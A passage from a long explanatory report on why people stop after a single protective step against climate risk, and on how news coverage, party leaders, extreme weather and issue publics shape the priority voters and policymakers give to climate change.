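Weber also sees a parallel in medicine. Radiologists often stop searching an X-ray after they find one abnormality, and so miss others. But the abnormality doesn't endanger the radiologist, who may have no fear to relieve. Radiologists could stop early because they think they have explained the patient's symptoms. The parallel therefore supports the claim that people stop too soon more than the claim that relief makes them stop.

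### Other reasons to stop after one step

A person who takes only one step may be short of money or time, or one step may be the sensible choice. Suppose a farmer expects to lose an average of $10,000 a year to drought. Irrigation would cost him $4,000 a year and prevent 80% of the loss, for a net gain of $4,000. Hardier seed would cost $2,000 and prevent half of the loss, a net gain of $3,000. Each is worth buying alone, but once he irrigates, only $2,000 of expected loss remains. The seed would then save him $1,000 and still cost $2,000. He should therefore only irrigate, and in a survey he would report a single action.

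He would also worry less after irrigating, because he would be in less danger. So a drop in worry alone doesn't establish the bias. The most informative test would be to give people a first step that is free, quick and nearly useless, and then see whether they take another.

| Why people stop after one step | After a free step that does little | What should get them to do more |
|---|---|---|
| The step relieved their worry | They stop | Reviving the worry |
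| They lack money or time | They carry on if they can afford to | More money or time |
| The step was the best option and left little to gain | They carry on | A further step that is worth its cost |
| They wrongly believe the step was enough | They stop | Learning how little it did |

Relief and mistaken belief are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because someone who learns that a step was useless may start worrying again. To separate them, researchers would have to assign the first step at random, measure worry before and after it, separately measure how much people think the step achieved, and record whether people actually take a second action. None of the studies of farmers described here did all of this.

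### What the Argentine farmers did

Hansen and colleagues looked for the bias among the Argentine farmers whose worries they had measured and found no sign of it. The 14 farmers made planting decisions for an imaginary farm and rated how much attention they expected to give to four things: dividing the land among crops, the details of planting maize, how to sell the crops, and other management. If one response crowded out the rest, farmers who planned to give more attention to one should have planned to give less to another. The ratings showed no significant negative correlations, with or without the forecast of a dry spring. After the forecast, average attention to selling crops rose from 7.8 to 8.4 out of 10, and attention to the other three stayed almost the same.

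Hansen and colleagues suggest that the experiment may have missed the bias because the decisions were hypothetical and the farmers rated all four at once. In their view, relief comes from acting, and these farmers had not yet acted. This is a fair point, but it means that the experiment could not have tested the mechanism properly, whatever the result.

The first step of the mechanism was also weak in this experiment. The forecast made farmers more worried about the climate, but most kept to the crop rotation their association recommended. The clearest change was on one of the two pieces of land, where farmers planted maize on an average of 1.5 of six plots, down from 1.9.

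The evidence for the bias comes from the farmers' reports of what they did on their own farms. Those who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) and less likely to have signed up for crop insurance (−0.47). Hansen and colleagues interpreted storage, irrigation and insurance as protection against the climate, and concluded that farmers who had one tended to go without the others.

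These correlations are fragile. Only 8% of the farmers irrigated, which is about two people, since no more than 27 answered any of the questionnaires. The published percentages fit a group of 23 in which 17 had storage, six did not, and both irrigators were among the six, which would produce a correlation of −0.52. But if two of the 23 had taken up irrigation for reasons unrelated to storage, both would have come from the six about 6% of the time, so the result could easily be a coincidence.

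The insurance figure is harder to interpret. If the same farmers gave yes-or-no answers about both, and 74% had storage and 83% used insurance, the correlation could not be below about −0.27. The reported −0.47 must therefore come from a different measure of insurance or a different set of farmers, or contain an error. Experience could also explain part of the negative correlation, because farmers who had been in business longer were less likely to buy insurance and had had more years to build storage.

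The same table of farm practices gives a direct reason to doubt the bias. Every farmer had used futures contracts to price crops in the 2001/02 season, 83% used crop insurance and 74% had storage. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 57% had all three kinds of protection. Most of them had not stopped after one step, though they may be unusual, because they were well-educated members of an association that spreads new farming methods.

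Later accounts made the evidence look stronger than it was. The 2006 article and Weber's *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* (2010) both cite the negative correlations between storage and the other two practices as support for the bias, but neither mentions in that discussion that the experiment found no evidence of it. The direct evidence among farmers consists of an early survey of 48 people and two doubtful correlations. The bias could still be real, since nobody has tested it well enough to reject it.

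### Does adapting to climate change make farmers complacent?

Researchers have since asked a related question about how adaptation (adjusting to the effects of climate change) affects people's views on mitigation (reducing the emissions that cause it). Farmers who have a way to adapt might feel safer and see less need for mitigation, an effect called risk compensation. Thinking about how to protect a farm might instead remind them of the danger and make them see more need for mitigation, which is called a risk salience effect.

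*Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025) tested the two against each other with 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. One group watched a 90-second video about how cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil, make a farm more resilient to climate change. Another watched a video about how cover crops help to reduce climate change, and a control group watched no video. Everyone then rated their support for a national agreement to cut emissions from agriculture.

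| | No video | Mitigation video | Adaptation video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favored the national agreement | 54% | 66% | 75% |
| Average support, from 1 to 7 | 4.47 | 4.80 | 4.92 |
| Later applied for a cover crop subsidy | 15.4% | 16.8% | 15.6% |

Farmers who learned about adapting became more supportive of mitigation, by about 0.44 points on the seven-point scale, and more concerned about the local effects of climate change. Both results fit risk salience and count against risk compensation. The adaptation video did not persuade farmers who had strongly opposed the agreement beforehand. The mitigation video had no reliable effect in the main analysis.

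Neither video changed what farmers did. About half of all participants said they intended to apply for the subsidy that autumn, but only 16% applied. Farmers who were more concerned about climate change were, if anything, less likely to apply, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which worry leads to action. The subsidy came with conditions, such as leaving the soil untilled until March, that may have deterred farmers who liked the idea.

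The experiment tested the effect of hearing about adaptation, whereas the single-action bias concerns people who have already acted. Farmers gave their opinion of the agreement minutes after the video, months before any of them could have planted a cover crop and felt relieved. A closer test would offer a random half of the farmers a generous subsidy for planting cover crops, then ask all of them after the harvest how worried they were and how much they supported mitigation.

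Other experiments that Byfuglien and colleagues review had similar but less consistent results. Evans and colleagues (2014) found that people became more willing to reduce emissions after answering questions about sea level rise and how their community could adapt. Carrico and colleagues (2015) found that mock newspaper articles about helping farmers adapt raised support for both adaptation and mitigation. Urban and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments in four countries, and thinking about adaptation beforehand improved attitudes toward mitigation in two of them. By contrast, Gardezi and Arbuckle (2020) suggest that farmers who expect technology to solve climate change may be less willing to take additional measures. Those farmers had not necessarily done anything, so their reluctance seems to come more from a belief about the future than from relief at having acted.

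### Spillover and moral licensing

There is much more research on spillover, the effect of one action on the likelihood of later actions or on support for policy. Someone who starts cycling to work may also begin to save electricity (positive spillover) or may reward herself with a flight (negative spillover). The single-action bias predicts negative spillover, but several other theories do too, so negative spillover would be only indirect evidence for the bias.

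Spillover is small on average. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined experiments in which researchers encouraged one environmental behavior and then measured another. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations. The last column converts them into percentage points for a question on which people would otherwise split evenly.

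| What researchers measured afterward | Average effect | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to do something else for the environment | +0.17 | +7 points |
| Actually doing something else | −0.03 | −1 point |
| Support for environmental policy | −0.01 | Less than −1 point |

So encouraging people to take one environmental step makes them somewhat more likely to say they will take another, but hardly affects whether they do. If most people stopped caring about a problem after a single act, the effects on behavior and policy support should be clearly negative. An average near zero can still result from large effects in opposite directions. Maki and colleagues found that spillover was more likely to be positive when the two behaviors were similar and when people acted for their own reasons, such as caring about the environment.

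**Moral licensing**, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to lapse afterward, is another possible source of negative spillover. It differs from the single-action bias because it can occur in people who were never worried. Either mechanism could lead someone who recycles to oppose a carbon tax.

Estimates of moral licensing have shrunk after correction for publication bias. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. However, journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which can inflate the average. *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for this with two statistical methods. One gave an effect of 0.18 and the other −0.05, which is close to zero.

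Rotella and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, which combines more than 100 experiments. The effect size for licensing was over 0.6 when other people could observe the good deed and under 0.15 when they could not. People may lapse mainly because they have already earned a good reputation, and less because they feel better about themselves. If so, licensing should matter more for visible acts, such as installing solar panels, than for less visible ones, such as turning down the heating.

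### From saving energy to opposing a carbon tax

Two studies come closest to testing whether small steps reduce demand for political action. Both found that such steps can reduce support for a carbon tax.

After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant and the shutdowns that followed, many Japanese households cut their electricity use. Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*, ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. He asked them about a tax increase on carbon emissions, but had a randomly chosen group first report which energy-saving actions they had taken. That group was less likely to support the tax than the others, and the difference was larger among people who had done more.

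Werfel chose the groups at random, so both had saved about the same amount of energy, and the difference in support must come from being reminded of saving energy. Reporting their actions seems to have led people to see individual action as more important compared with government regulation, and energy and environmental sustainability as a less important issue. The second change is a fall in priority, with no sign that people had stopped believing in the problem.

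Werfel's explanation is that people thought they had already made enough progress. This resembles the single-action bias, but it relies on a judgment about progress rather than the drop in worry that Weber describes, which the study does not establish. Japan after Fukushima was also unusual because households had made a large, public and collective effort. People elsewhere who remember sorting their trash may have less reason to think their country has done its share.

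*Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) found that people were less supportive of a carbon tax when they could also consider an easier policy, even though a government could adopt both. The easier policy was a nudge, which steers people's choices without forbidding anything or changing prices much. It would enroll households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. The result held across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking.

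According to Hagmann and colleagues, the nudge gives people false hope that a country can solve the problem without much cost. To test this, they told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. The nudge then no longer reduced support for the tax, and support for the nudge itself did not fall.

That result suggests that the effect comes more from mistaken belief than from relief. The participants had taken no action to feel relieved about, and correct information was enough to remove the effect. The result is also encouraging for anyone who wants people to support both small and large measures, because providing information is easier than keeping people worried.

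Other experiments have found that attention to personal behavior does little harm to policy support. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) concludes that focusing on personal sustainable behavior "rarely hinders and can boost climate policy support." Weber is the researcher who proposed the single-action bias. Given these findings and the near-zero average in the meta-analysis, the Japanese result probably depends on particular conditions and is not typical.

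### When people stop and when they go on

People seem most likely to stop after one step when they believe it has largely solved the problem and the next step would cost them much more. Both conditions held in the carbon tax experiments. They are also common in climate politics, where people often overestimate what recycling achieves and the most effective policies have visible costs. The Environmental Voter Project found that few people think of political solutions to climate change. That would make stopping early more likely, because people who see climate change as a household matter can think that changes at home are enough.

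One step is more likely to lead to another when the two are similar, when people act out of their own convictions, or when the first step makes the danger more vivid, as the adaptation video did. Motives may also matter because relief can end action prompted by fear, while a sense of duty remains after the first good deed. Weber argues on similar grounds that rules based on moral or social responsibility may be the best hope for lasting action, and she warns that frightening people could produce a single hasty response. Her argument is plausible, but there is about as little evidence for it as for the bias itself.

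Roston extended the idea from individuals to countries in September 2022, when he suggested that Americans might consider climate policy finished once Congress had passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in the country's history. Liberal Democrats did become less likely to call global warming very important to their vote, but the decline continued into 2025, when a new administration was undoing climate policy and any relief should have worn off. Political scientists also have a simpler explanation, that demand falls after a government acts because people who wanted more of a policy have got some of it.

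## What moves an accepted risk up the public's list

Americans' worry about climate change has risen and fallen much faster than the climate has changed. *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, from The Journalist's Resource, reports that 26% of Americans told Gallup in 2004 they worried "a great deal" about global warming. The share rose to 41% in 2007 and fell to 28% in 2010. Researchers attribute such swings mainly to events, news coverage, signals from political leaders and organized campaigns. Most of their American studies measure worry or concern, which pollsters have tracked more often than whether people consider the issue a priority.

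### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that Americans rarely pay close attention to a domestic problem for long, even when it remains largely unsolved. He described a cycle with five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** Conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
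2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, or something else, make people suddenly aware of the problem and confident that society can solve it quickly.
3. **Realizing the cost.** People gradually learn that a solution would take a lot of money and major sacrifices, partly because millions of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. **Declining interest.** Some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and others get bored. By then another problem has usually reached the second stage.
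5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programs that governments created at its peak usually survive.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if it hurt a minority much more than everyone else, if a majority or a powerful group benefited from its causes, and if it was no longer exciting to watch. Smog fits well because it comes largely from cars that millions of people want to keep driving.

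Americans' worry about global warming matches the middle of the cycle. It rose by 15 percentage points between 2004 and 2007, a period that included Hurricane Katrina and former vice president Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. Congress then debated laws that would have made fossil fuels more expensive, and worry fell back. The later figures don't fit the cycle, because worry recovered and has stayed high for the past decade, a long time for one of the occasional revivals that Downs allowed for.

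News coverage has followed the cycle more closely. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder monitors 131 news sources in 59 countries. Its 2025 report, *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming*, found that coverage that year was 38% below its 2021 peak and ranked tenth in the past 22 years. Coverage peaked around the Glasgow climate summit, according to *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* reports that climate stories averaged 2.2% of news content from January 2021 to November 2024, and 1.2% from then until March 2026.

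Downs's theory is hard to refute because he let the length of each stage vary, so almost any rise followed by a fall will fit it. The decline after 2007 also has possible causes besides cost and boredom, including the recession and the parties' fight over climate legislation.

### What news coverage changes

People tend to consider a subject important when the news media emphasize it, an effect researchers call agenda-setting. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote the best-known description of it in 1963, saying that the press is much better at telling people what to think about than what to think. Walgrave and Van Aelst, in *The contingency of the mass media*, report that many studies around the world have found firm correlations between media and public priorities.

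Suppose Ruth, the voter in Phoenix, hears about inflation on the news every evening for a month. Her opinion of climate science stays the same, but when a pollster calls, she now thinks of prices first.

In the 1972 study that made the idea of agenda-setting famous, McCombs and Shaw ranked five campaign issues by their prominence in the news and by their importance to voters, and the two rankings were very similar. The similarity doesn't establish that news coverage changed voters' priorities, because editors also choose subjects their readers already care about, and an event such as a war will get the attention of both editors and readers.

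Recent American figures on climate change look consistent with agenda-setting. Coverage has fallen a long way since 2021, and fewer voters now choose global warming as their top issue, although worry has held steady. But this is a single episode, and other problems became more pressing in the same years, which could also explain why fewer voters put global warming first.

### One issue at another's expense

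*Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (Zhu, 1992) argues that agenda-setting is a zero-sum game, in which an issue can gain attention only if others lose it. An American network newscast at the time had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had room for seven or eight. New channels could supply more news, but audiences had no more time to follow it. Even when surveys let people name as many important issues as they wanted, the average person named no more than four or five.

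For two competing issues, Zhu's model comes down to this:

change in *P* = *b* × *M* × *Q* − *c* × *N* × *P*

*P* is the percentage of people who name the first issue as the most important problem, and *M* is the number of news stories about it. *Q* is the percentage who name the rival issue, and *N* is the number of news stories about that issue. The first term represents people who switch from the rival issue to the first, and the second represents those who switch the other way. The constants *b* and *c* measure how strongly coverage shifts people between the issues.

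Suppose 10% of people name a war and 20% name the budget deficit. In one week reporters produce 30 stories about the war and 10 about the deficit, and both constants are 0.01. The war gains 0.01 × 30 × 20 = 6 points and loses 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1 point. Both issues end at 15%, so the share of people naming the deficit has fallen by a quarter even though reporters kept covering it.

Zhu tested the model on the deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession between June 1990 and April 1991. War coverage drew public concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and deficit coverage drew concern away from the war around the federal government shutdown in October. But coverage of the war or the deficit increased concern about the recession, perhaps because reporters often speculated about the damage to the economy. Coverage of the recession itself had no significant effect.

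Zhu counted four of the six relationships as support for the theory, but only two of those four were statistically significant. He had 16 polls for 48 weeks, so at least two-thirds of his weekly opinion figures were estimates based on the polls before and after. His national totals could not show whether individuals switched from one issue to another. The theory probably works better for news space than for public concern.

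Sports tournaments are a cleaner test of competition for news space because their dates don't depend on the climate. Peisker, Hoffmann and Muttarak (2026), in *Climate news mediates extreme weather effects on climate change concern*, analyzed 1.2 million European news articles from 2014 to 2019 and found that climate coverage fell during major tournaments such as football World Cups. They also cite Eisensee and Strömberg's finding that the Summer Olympics reduced American coverage of natural disasters, and with it the aid victims received.

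Political news can displace climate coverage for much longer than a tournament does. The environmental news site Grist blames the long decline in coverage on COVID-19 and, more recently, on the Trump administration and the war on Iran. In March 2026, global newspaper coverage of climate change was 38% lower than a year earlier, according to MeCCO's *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026).

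### Party leaders and other causes compared

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) is one of the few studies that compares all these forces over the same period. It combines the available surveys into a quarterly index of how much of a threat Americans considered climate change from 2002 to 2010, then examines which events and trends accounted for the index's rises and falls. The table is based on a summary of the study, *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012).

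| Possible cause | Effect on public concern |
|---|---|
| Statements and votes by party leaders | Largest single effect, in either direction |
| Wars and the 2008 recession | Lowered it |
| Amount of news coverage | Raised it significantly |
| *An Inconvenient Truth* | Raised it strongly for about a year |
| Other information campaigns | Little effect |
| Major scientific reports and popular science articles | Raised it slightly |
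| Droughts, hurricanes, heat waves and floods | None |

Statements by Democrats in Congress calling for action raised concern about climate change the most, and Republican votes against environmental measures lowered it the most. Brulle and Jenkins explain that few people study climate change themselves, and that people instead learn from the news where politicians stand and follow the ones they trust. Concern declined in 2007 as Republicans began to question how serious the problem was. It rose briefly in 2009 when House Democrats pushed for a climate bill, then fell sharply during the Republican campaign against the Senate version.

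State of the Planet's *What Really Sways Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012) reports that the model accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in concern. This figure is less conclusive than it sounds, because nine years contain only 36 quarters, and with so few observations and so many possible causes, a model can fit well partly by luck. Republican opposition also hardened during the recession, so their effects are hard to separate.

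Carmichael and Brulle later extended the data to the end of 2013. They again found that party leaders mattered, along with advocacy by political movements and the state of the economy. News coverage also had an important influence, but leaders and economic conditions largely determined the amount of coverage. So coverage seems to be partly a way for politicians to reach the public, and counting it as a separate influence may exaggerate its role. Publicizing scientific information had no effect.

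Weather influenced concern in this longer series, although it hadn't in the shorter one. Carmichael and Brulle had 52 observations, and they caution that their full model probably has too many variables for that number. Because the two studies share most of their data, the second does not independently confirm the first. Still, the finding about party leaders held in both, despite the change of period and method.

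A national average can also hide opposite reactions. Peisker and colleagues note in their review of this research that news coverage increases concern particularly among Democrats.

### How much extreme weather matters

Disasters have a small average effect on public opinion about climate change. Across 302 pooled studies, the correlation between experience of climate-related events and awareness of climate change was only about 0.10.

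Part of the reason is that most disasters affect few people directly. State of the Planet mentions that British flood victims became more concerned about climate change. But if a flood hits 2% of a country's population and makes an extra 10% of them very worried, the share of the country that is very worried rises by only 0.2 percentage points, far too little for a poll to detect.

Heat reaches whole regions at once and has a clearer effect. Peisker and colleagues combined their news data with surveys of about 620,000 people in 200 regions of 22 European countries, comparing each region with itself at different times in the same year. After unusually warm weeks, more people named climate change as one of the two most important issues facing the EU. A one-standard-deviation increase in unusual warmth raised that share by about 0.15 standard deviations, measured against the region's normal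 fluctuations within a year. This is one of the few studies of how weather affects the rank people give climate change.

National news accounted for an estimated 12% to 15% of that effect, and regional news had no significant influence on concern. The estimate for national news is fragile, because even a weak unmeasured influence on both coverage and concern could explain it. Since the study looked at the weather over the previous four weeks, it shows a quick response but doesn't show whether that response lasts.

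Other evidence suggests that the response fades. Inside Climate News reports in *Many People Aren't Connecting the Dots Between Climate Change and Extreme Weather* that a 2024 study found fires were the only events that had a significant effect on support for climate action, and that the effect was small and short-lived. In Germany, Hoenow and colleagues compared people in districts hit by the 2021 floods with people elsewhere, using several surveys and a chance to donate money. The University of Hamburg's *Linking climate and extreme weather* explains that people who had experienced the floods were not necessarily more supportive of climate protection.

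Comparisons between countries show a similar pattern. People in Oceania are the most likely to report a recent hazard, but South Americans are the most likely to call climate change a very serious threat, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide* (2025). Ghasemi (2025) describes a global survey in which people in countries more exposed to disasters were generally no more supportive of climate policy. Wildfires seemed to be an exception until the researchers accounted for each country's land area and general belief in climate change.

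The survey's main report, *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, found that support for climate policy depended more on whether people blamed climate change for extreme weather. The causation could also run the other way, because someone who already wants climate policy may be quicker to blame climate change for a flood. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs the Yale climate program, told Inside Climate News that most people don't connect extreme weather to climate change on their own. His research found that Americans exposed to more hot, dry days were more likely to say they had experienced global warming, but heavier rain had no such effect.

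### Why slow harms gain least

Reporters have no particular day on which to cover a slow harm. Peisker and colleagues found signs that national climate news affects concern only when there is a lot of it at once, though allowing for this did not make their model fit the data any better. Suppose newspapers publish 120 stories in one month about a factory explosion, and 120 over a year, at 10 a month, about a pollutant building up in drinking water. If coverage changes people's priorities only above 50 stories a month, the explosion will move up their list but the pollutant will not.

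The victims of slow harms are also hard to see. Extreme heat killed more than 24,000 people in Europe in 2025, according to CU Boulder's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025* (2026). Many people who die in heat waves are old or already ill, and their deaths look ordinary until statisticians compare the total with that of a normal summer. The Los Angeles fires and catastrophic floods in Southeast Asia also happened in 2025, but media coverage of climate change still fell.

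A culprit is even harder to find when most people contribute to the harm. Voters can be angry at a company that spills oil, but few are angry at everyone who drives to work, and a politician who tries to reduce driving will burden many of the people whose support she needs. Downs described this situation in his third stage, and it gives party leaders a reason to avoid the subject or oppose action on it. COVID-19 also had no obvious culprit, but it closed schools and filled hospitals within weeks.

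These disadvantages reinforce one another. A risk gets less coverage when there is no event to report, and people who see less coverage are less likely to connect what they experience with its cause. Politicians who see little public interest then have less reason to raise the issue.

### Issues that rose without a disaster

Campaigns can sometimes raise public concern without a new disaster. Brulle and Jenkins found that *An Inconvenient Truth* was the only information campaign that strongly raised Americans' concern about climate change. Hurricane Katrina, which struck less than a year before the film's release, may have made audiences more receptive, although Brulle and Jenkins found no effect of hurricanes on concern in their model.

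The school strikes for the climate are a better example because they raised the issue's rank. Peisker and colleagues found that climate activism, like UN climate conferences, increased European coverage of climate change. In 2019, after the strikes had spread, around 15% of people in southern and eastern regions and around 30% in northern and western ones named climate change as one of the EU's two most important issues. But concern had been rising since 2016, so the strikes cannot account for all of the increase.

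The campaign against smoking succeeded over decades, even though smoking kills slowly and in private. *A linear approach to issue attention* (2013) summarizes work by the political scientists Rogan Kersh and James Morone, who identify several triggers that lead governments to act on habits like smoking. These include research that establishes the danger, growing social disapproval, pressure from interest groups and the portrayal of an industry as a villain. None of these requires a disaster, and the last gives the public someone to blame. But Kersh and Morone explain government action, and governments can regulate smoking even if few voters ever name it as their country's most important problem.

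Climate campaigners have had more trouble making attention last. The film's effect wore off within about a year, before Congress took up its major climate bills. Downs's fifth stage suggests that this timing matters because programs that governments create while the public is paying attention usually continue after it stops. A short rise in concern can therefore have lasting results if a bill is ready.

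## How public priorities reach votes and policy

A legislator who wants to keep her seat has to consider both how many voters favor a bill and how many would change their vote over it. Suppose her district has 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 favor a climate bill and 30,000 oppose it. If backing the bill would win her the votes of 2% of its supporters but lose her the votes of 10% of its opponents, she would gain 1,400 votes and lose 3,000. She would therefore do better to vote against the bill, even though most of her constituents want it.

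Persuading more people hardly changes this. If a campaign wins over 10,000 of the less committed opponents, support rises to 80% and her gain rises to 1,600 votes, but the 3,000 angry opponents remain. It would help the bill more if the share of supporters prepared to base their vote on it rose from 2% to 5%, which would bring her 3,500 votes without any converts.

### Issue publics

The voters who would switch over an issue are the committed minorities called issue publics. Krosnick (1990) concluded in *Government policy and citizen passion* that Americans form many small issue publics and that most people belong to very few. Self-interest, social identity and deeply held values determine which ones a person joins. Members think about their issue often, see rival candidates as far apart on it, and choose between presidential candidates partly on that issue.

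Their opinions are also hard to change, even for politicians they trust. Barber and Pope (2023) surveyed the same people twice and found that party leaders had less influence on people's positions when those people considered the issue important. Members of issue publics tend to be well informed and politically active, according to research that Claassen and Nicholson (2013) review. A small group can therefore supply many of the letters, donations and campaign volunteers that a politician receives on an issue.

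### Do people vote on the issues they call important?

It is less clear that people who call an issue important give it more weight when they vote. Leeper and Robison, in *More Important, but for What Exactly?*, tested this with American election surveys from 1980 to 2008. The surveys asked people where they and the presidential candidates stood on various issues and how important each issue was to them personally. If importance matters, a candidate's position on an issue should predict votes better among people who consider the issue important.

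Forty-eight tests compared how much candidates' positions on an issue affected the votes of people who rated its importance above the median and those who rated it below. The effect was expected to be larger in the above-median group, and on average it was, by about 5 percentage points. But the difference was in that direction and statistically significant in only eight tests, when chance alone would have produced two or three significant results. In 12 tests, the effect was larger in the below-median group.

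Leeper and Robison also ran a conjoint experiment in December 2016. They asked people how important several issues were to them, and about a week later had 743 of them choose one candidate from each of five pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. On three of the five issues, including a carbon trading system, a candidate's position had about the same influence regardless of how important people had said the issue was. Among people who rated the issue as more important, a candidate's position seemed to have more influence on taxes on the rich and less on sending troops against the Islamic State, but neither difference was statistically significant. By comparison, belonging to the respondent's own party raised a candidate's chance of being chosen by about 22 percentage points.

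These results weaken Krosnick's claim about voting. Leeper and Robison note that in Krosnick's own earlier study, importance made a significant difference in eight of 13 tests, but in only two once he accounted for party and ideology. People may also be poor judges of what matters to them. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2020) note in *A Choice‐Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate* that people asked for their most important issue often name one they have heard a lot about. The three researchers therefore infer importance from people's choices.

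However, the experiment had too few participants to show much about issue publics. If 1% of voters put global warming first, a sample of 743 would include about seven of them. Leeper and Robison also chose the issues, so someone who votes entirely on abortion or gun control could not have shown it. Their evidence is strongest against treating the large share of people who rate an issue "very important" as a bloc of votes. It doesn't show how the few people devoted to an issue vote or what they do between elections.

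### Climate opinion in presidential elections

An issue can affect an election even if few voters rank it first. The main evidence on climate change comes from *Climate change opinion and recent presidential elections* (2024), a report by Matthew Burgess and colleagues. They used surveys of thousands of voters in 2016 and 2020 to estimate how opinions on climate change affected the presidential vote, after accounting for demographics and opinions on other issues. They made these estimates with two statistical methods, logistic regression and probability forests, and then modeled how a different popular vote would have affected the Electoral College result.

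The surveys described in *Putting climate on the ballot* (Burgess, 2024) covered 22 issues. In 2020, 67% of voters called climate change somewhat or very important, up from 62% in 2016, and 77% of that group supported Joe Biden. The Jerusalem Post reports that Biden led by 75 percentage points among those who called it very important. The issue shifted the national margin toward Biden by an estimated 3 points or more. He won the popular vote by about 4.5 points, so without that shift he would still have led nationally but would probably have lost the Electoral College.

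An issue that only a few percent of voters put first could still have a 3-point effect. If 1.5% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 3 points, because each of them takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. Burgess suggests that a candidate who denies basic climate science might lose the trust of some moderate voters who care more about other things. Biden's margins in Georgia and Wisconsin were much smaller than 3 points, at 0.2% and 0.6% of the votes cast.

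The estimate depends on how well the models separate climate opinion from party loyalty. Many Democrats may call climate change important because they are Democrats, and would have voted for Biden anyway. Controlling for 21 other issues removes some of the influence of party loyalty but probably not all of it, since no survey covers every reason a person supports a party. Burgess writes in a later article, *Climate change did not cost Democrats the 2024 election*, that the size of the effect is "impossible to estimate precisely," although he is confident that the issue helped Democrats in both elections.

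An issue can win a party votes but not enough to win an election. In 2024, 7% of voters in an exit poll named climate change as the country's most important issue, nearly twice the share in 2020, according to Grist, but the Democrats lost. *Conventional wisdom says climate change is a losing issue for Trump opponents* (Yoder, 2026) cites a survey in which swing voters saw climate efforts as a reason to prefer Kamala Harris to Donald Trump, by 21 points. But Trump led by wide margins among these voters on inflation, the economy and immigration, which they cared about more.

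Many Democratic politicians have since stopped talking about climate change, partly because it ranks so low in polls. The political scientist Matto Mildenberger told Yoder that the evidence points to a "very small net benefit" from raising it. Avoiding the subject could also make its low rank permanent, because voters can't reward a candidate for a position they never hear about.

There is less evidence on how priorities affect laws. *The importance of salience* (Bromley-Trujillo and Poe, 2018) examines how the salience of environmental issues influences whether American states adopt climate policies. Representatives in Congress are more likely to vote for climate measures if a larger majority in their state holds "green" opinions, and if more people there are passionate about the subject. Pressure from voters could explain both patterns, but states with many committed environmentalists also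 tend to elect politicians who already agree with them.

### The public as a thermostat

Success can reduce demand for further action. Wlezien and another political scientist, Stuart Soroka, compare the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. Their model is:

R = P* − P

R is the public's demand for more policy, P* is the level of policy it prefers, and P is the current level. The gap between P* and P is much the same as the one in Wlezien's account of the most important problem, except that its direction matters here, since a negative R means that people want less policy.

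Suppose climate policy can range from 0 to 10 and now stands at 3. Of 100 voters, 20 prefer a level of 2, 30 prefer 4 and 50 prefer 6. The average preferred level is 4.6, so average demand for more policy is 4.6 − 3 = 1.6, and 80 voters want more. Congress then passes a law that raises the level to 4. Average demand falls to 0.6, and only 50 voters still want more. Demand can fall this way without anyone becoming less worried, changing their preferred level or feeling the personal relief that the single-action bias assumes. If a new government repeals the law, demand returns to 1.6.

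Wlezien and Soroka found this pattern in the United States, Britain and Canada, mainly in opinion on government spending. It is clearest for prominent subjects such as defense, because people can react only to changes they notice. In the model, politicians also respond to public demand, which keeps policy from drifting far from what people want.

Recent American opinion on climate change fits the model fairly well. Burgess's later article reports that in 2023, near the height of Biden's climate policy, far more Americans said the president should do more about global warming than said he shouldn't. That majority had grown considerably by 2026, after Trump had reversed much of the policy. Some of the growth could come from Democrats' hostility to Trump, which the model does not cover.

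Over the same period, slightly fewer voters said global warming was very important to their vote. Officials can learn from thermostatic opinion whether people want more or less of a policy, but not how many will base their vote on it. They also learn little about how to design the policy. "Do more about the climate" could mean a carbon tax, subsidies for batteries or stricter rules for power plants, and people who follow the details will have the most influence over the choice.

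### Voters reward relief more than preparation

The thermostat works badly if voters don't notice what government does. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared how federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness affected presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief was mostly direct payments to people who had suffered losses. Preparedness included flood control, training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes.

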